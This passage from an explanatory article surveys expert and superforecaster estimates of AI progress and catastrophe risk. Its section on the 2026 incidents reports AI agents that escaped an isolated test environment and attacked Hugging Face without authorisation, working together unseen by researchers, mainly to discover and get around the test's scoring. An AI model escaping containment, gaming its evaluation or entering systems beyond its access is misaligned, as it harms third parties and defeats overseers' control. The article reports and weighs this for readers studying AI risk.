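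Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This is a reason to give a group's median more weight than any one famous researcher's estimate.

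#### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about existential risk. This result gives little support to either side, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI (one was about the cost of hydrogen, for example). The next batch of questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

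Superforecasters who accept that they underestimated how fast AI would advance might raise their estimates of the danger, but probably not by much. Even when told to assume AGI by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%.

Superforecasters and experts both seem to be raising their estimates of how important AI will be. LEAP uses a scale on which electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. Among panelists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months.

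Experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are no higher than in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 0.35% and 5%. The 2050 figure may be lower because different people were asked, not because experts changed their minds. Still, it counts against the idea that experts would become much more frightened once they saw how fast AI was improving.

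### Old answers in new reports

Surveys take so long to publish that their results can describe opinions about a previous generation of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues collected answers in June and July 2024 and published the paper in 2026, although AI Impacts notes that Nature Briefing had already covered the work in 2025. The latest ESPAI answers date from December 2024 and appeared 21 months later. Respondents to both surveys answered before AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and before hundreds of agents attacked a company together.

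A newspaper that reports in autumn 2026 what researchers "now" believe is therefore presenting old answers as current, which matters more for some questions than for others. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%. Between 2023 and 2024, the date moved another five years closer, while the share of researchers seriously concerned about false information fell slightly, from 86% to 83%. Researchers' dates seem to change faster than their opinions about danger. An old answer about danger may therefore still roughly match what researchers think, unless something has changed how they expect AI to behave.

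The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to shorten the wait with a dashboard where language models continually estimate the chance of catastrophe. The institute says the best models are nearly as accurate as superforecasters. But for models, as for people, accuracy on ordinary questions proves little about how well they can forecast extinction. The models also learned from human writing, which includes earlier surveys and arguments about AI risk.

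### The 2026 incidents

Something of that kind may have happened in 2026, when AI agents being tested entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, carried out at OpenAI's invitation. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and get around the scoring. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr.

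People who fear a loss of control see this as an early example. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they worked together to do it, and the researchers running the test didn't know it was happening. The L.A. Times says the chance of accidental harm grows as people give agents more responsibility.

In the 2023 ESPAI, 82% of respondents thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Some already did so in the July attack, 17 years earlier. Respondents were more doubtful that AI would act to gain power, and the attack doesn't settle that question. The agents gained access to other people's computers, but apparently to do well on a test rather than to keep that access.

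Others see the incident as an ordinary failure of security and supervision, in which a company gave capable hacking software a task, isolated it badly and didn't watch it closely enough. Better isolation and monitoring would reduce the danger, whatever the agents' goals. Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes Hussein Abbass, a professor at UNSW Canberra, who calls the incident a "seismic shift in cybersecurity" and wants urgent action from governments and companies. It also reports figures that put the incident in proportion, from Netskope, a security firm that sells protection against data leaks. About 88% of the firm's alerts came from employees who copied sensitive data into AI systems, which involves no rogue agents, and 9% came from AI tools that passed on data they shouldn't have.

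Both readings fit what happened in July, but they differ over whether security will keep up. If engineers can close such gaps faster than better agents find new ones, the incidents will look like the early accidents of any technology. But according to Information Age, humans couldn't contain the agents, and Hugging Face succeeded only with the help of another AI model, after the safety rules of leading American models had blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack. This shows that AI can help defenders, but also that they may come to depend on it.

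The attack was far too small to count as the major harm that most LEAP experts expect by 2050, since it isn't known to have killed anyone or caused damage anywhere near $100 billion. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this towards the panel's forecast about governments restricting the first release of an AI system, because the models had already been released.

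### Polls since July

Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, in one of the few polls of specialists taken after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Playtech.ro, most respondents thought the major risks come from how people use AI and how its spread affects society. This is close to what the London team found in 2024, so the incidents don't seem to have overturned researchers' priorities. Almost half expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative.

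In a news outlet's online poll of 103 people, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, probably in the same poll. In ESPAI's December 2024 answers, 34% preferred a slower pace. The increase since then could be real, but the questions differed. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of almost ten points, and an online poll may be less accurate.

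The answers about AGI are also hard to interpret. Two thirds of respondents thought AGI already exists or will within five years, including 22.3% who thought it exists now. But 52.4% said it requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers. About a quarter thought AI can already improve itself with little human help. Klainerman more cautiously argues that a system's ability to change its own code doesn't by itself show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

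People have given higher estimates of the risk in interviews. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies and published the first 12 in autumn 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade says that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

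LEAP could better show whether experts have become more worried, because its panelists estimated the risk of catastrophe only weeks before the July attack. But its next wave was about AI's benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The institute would have to ask the same people the earlier questions again.
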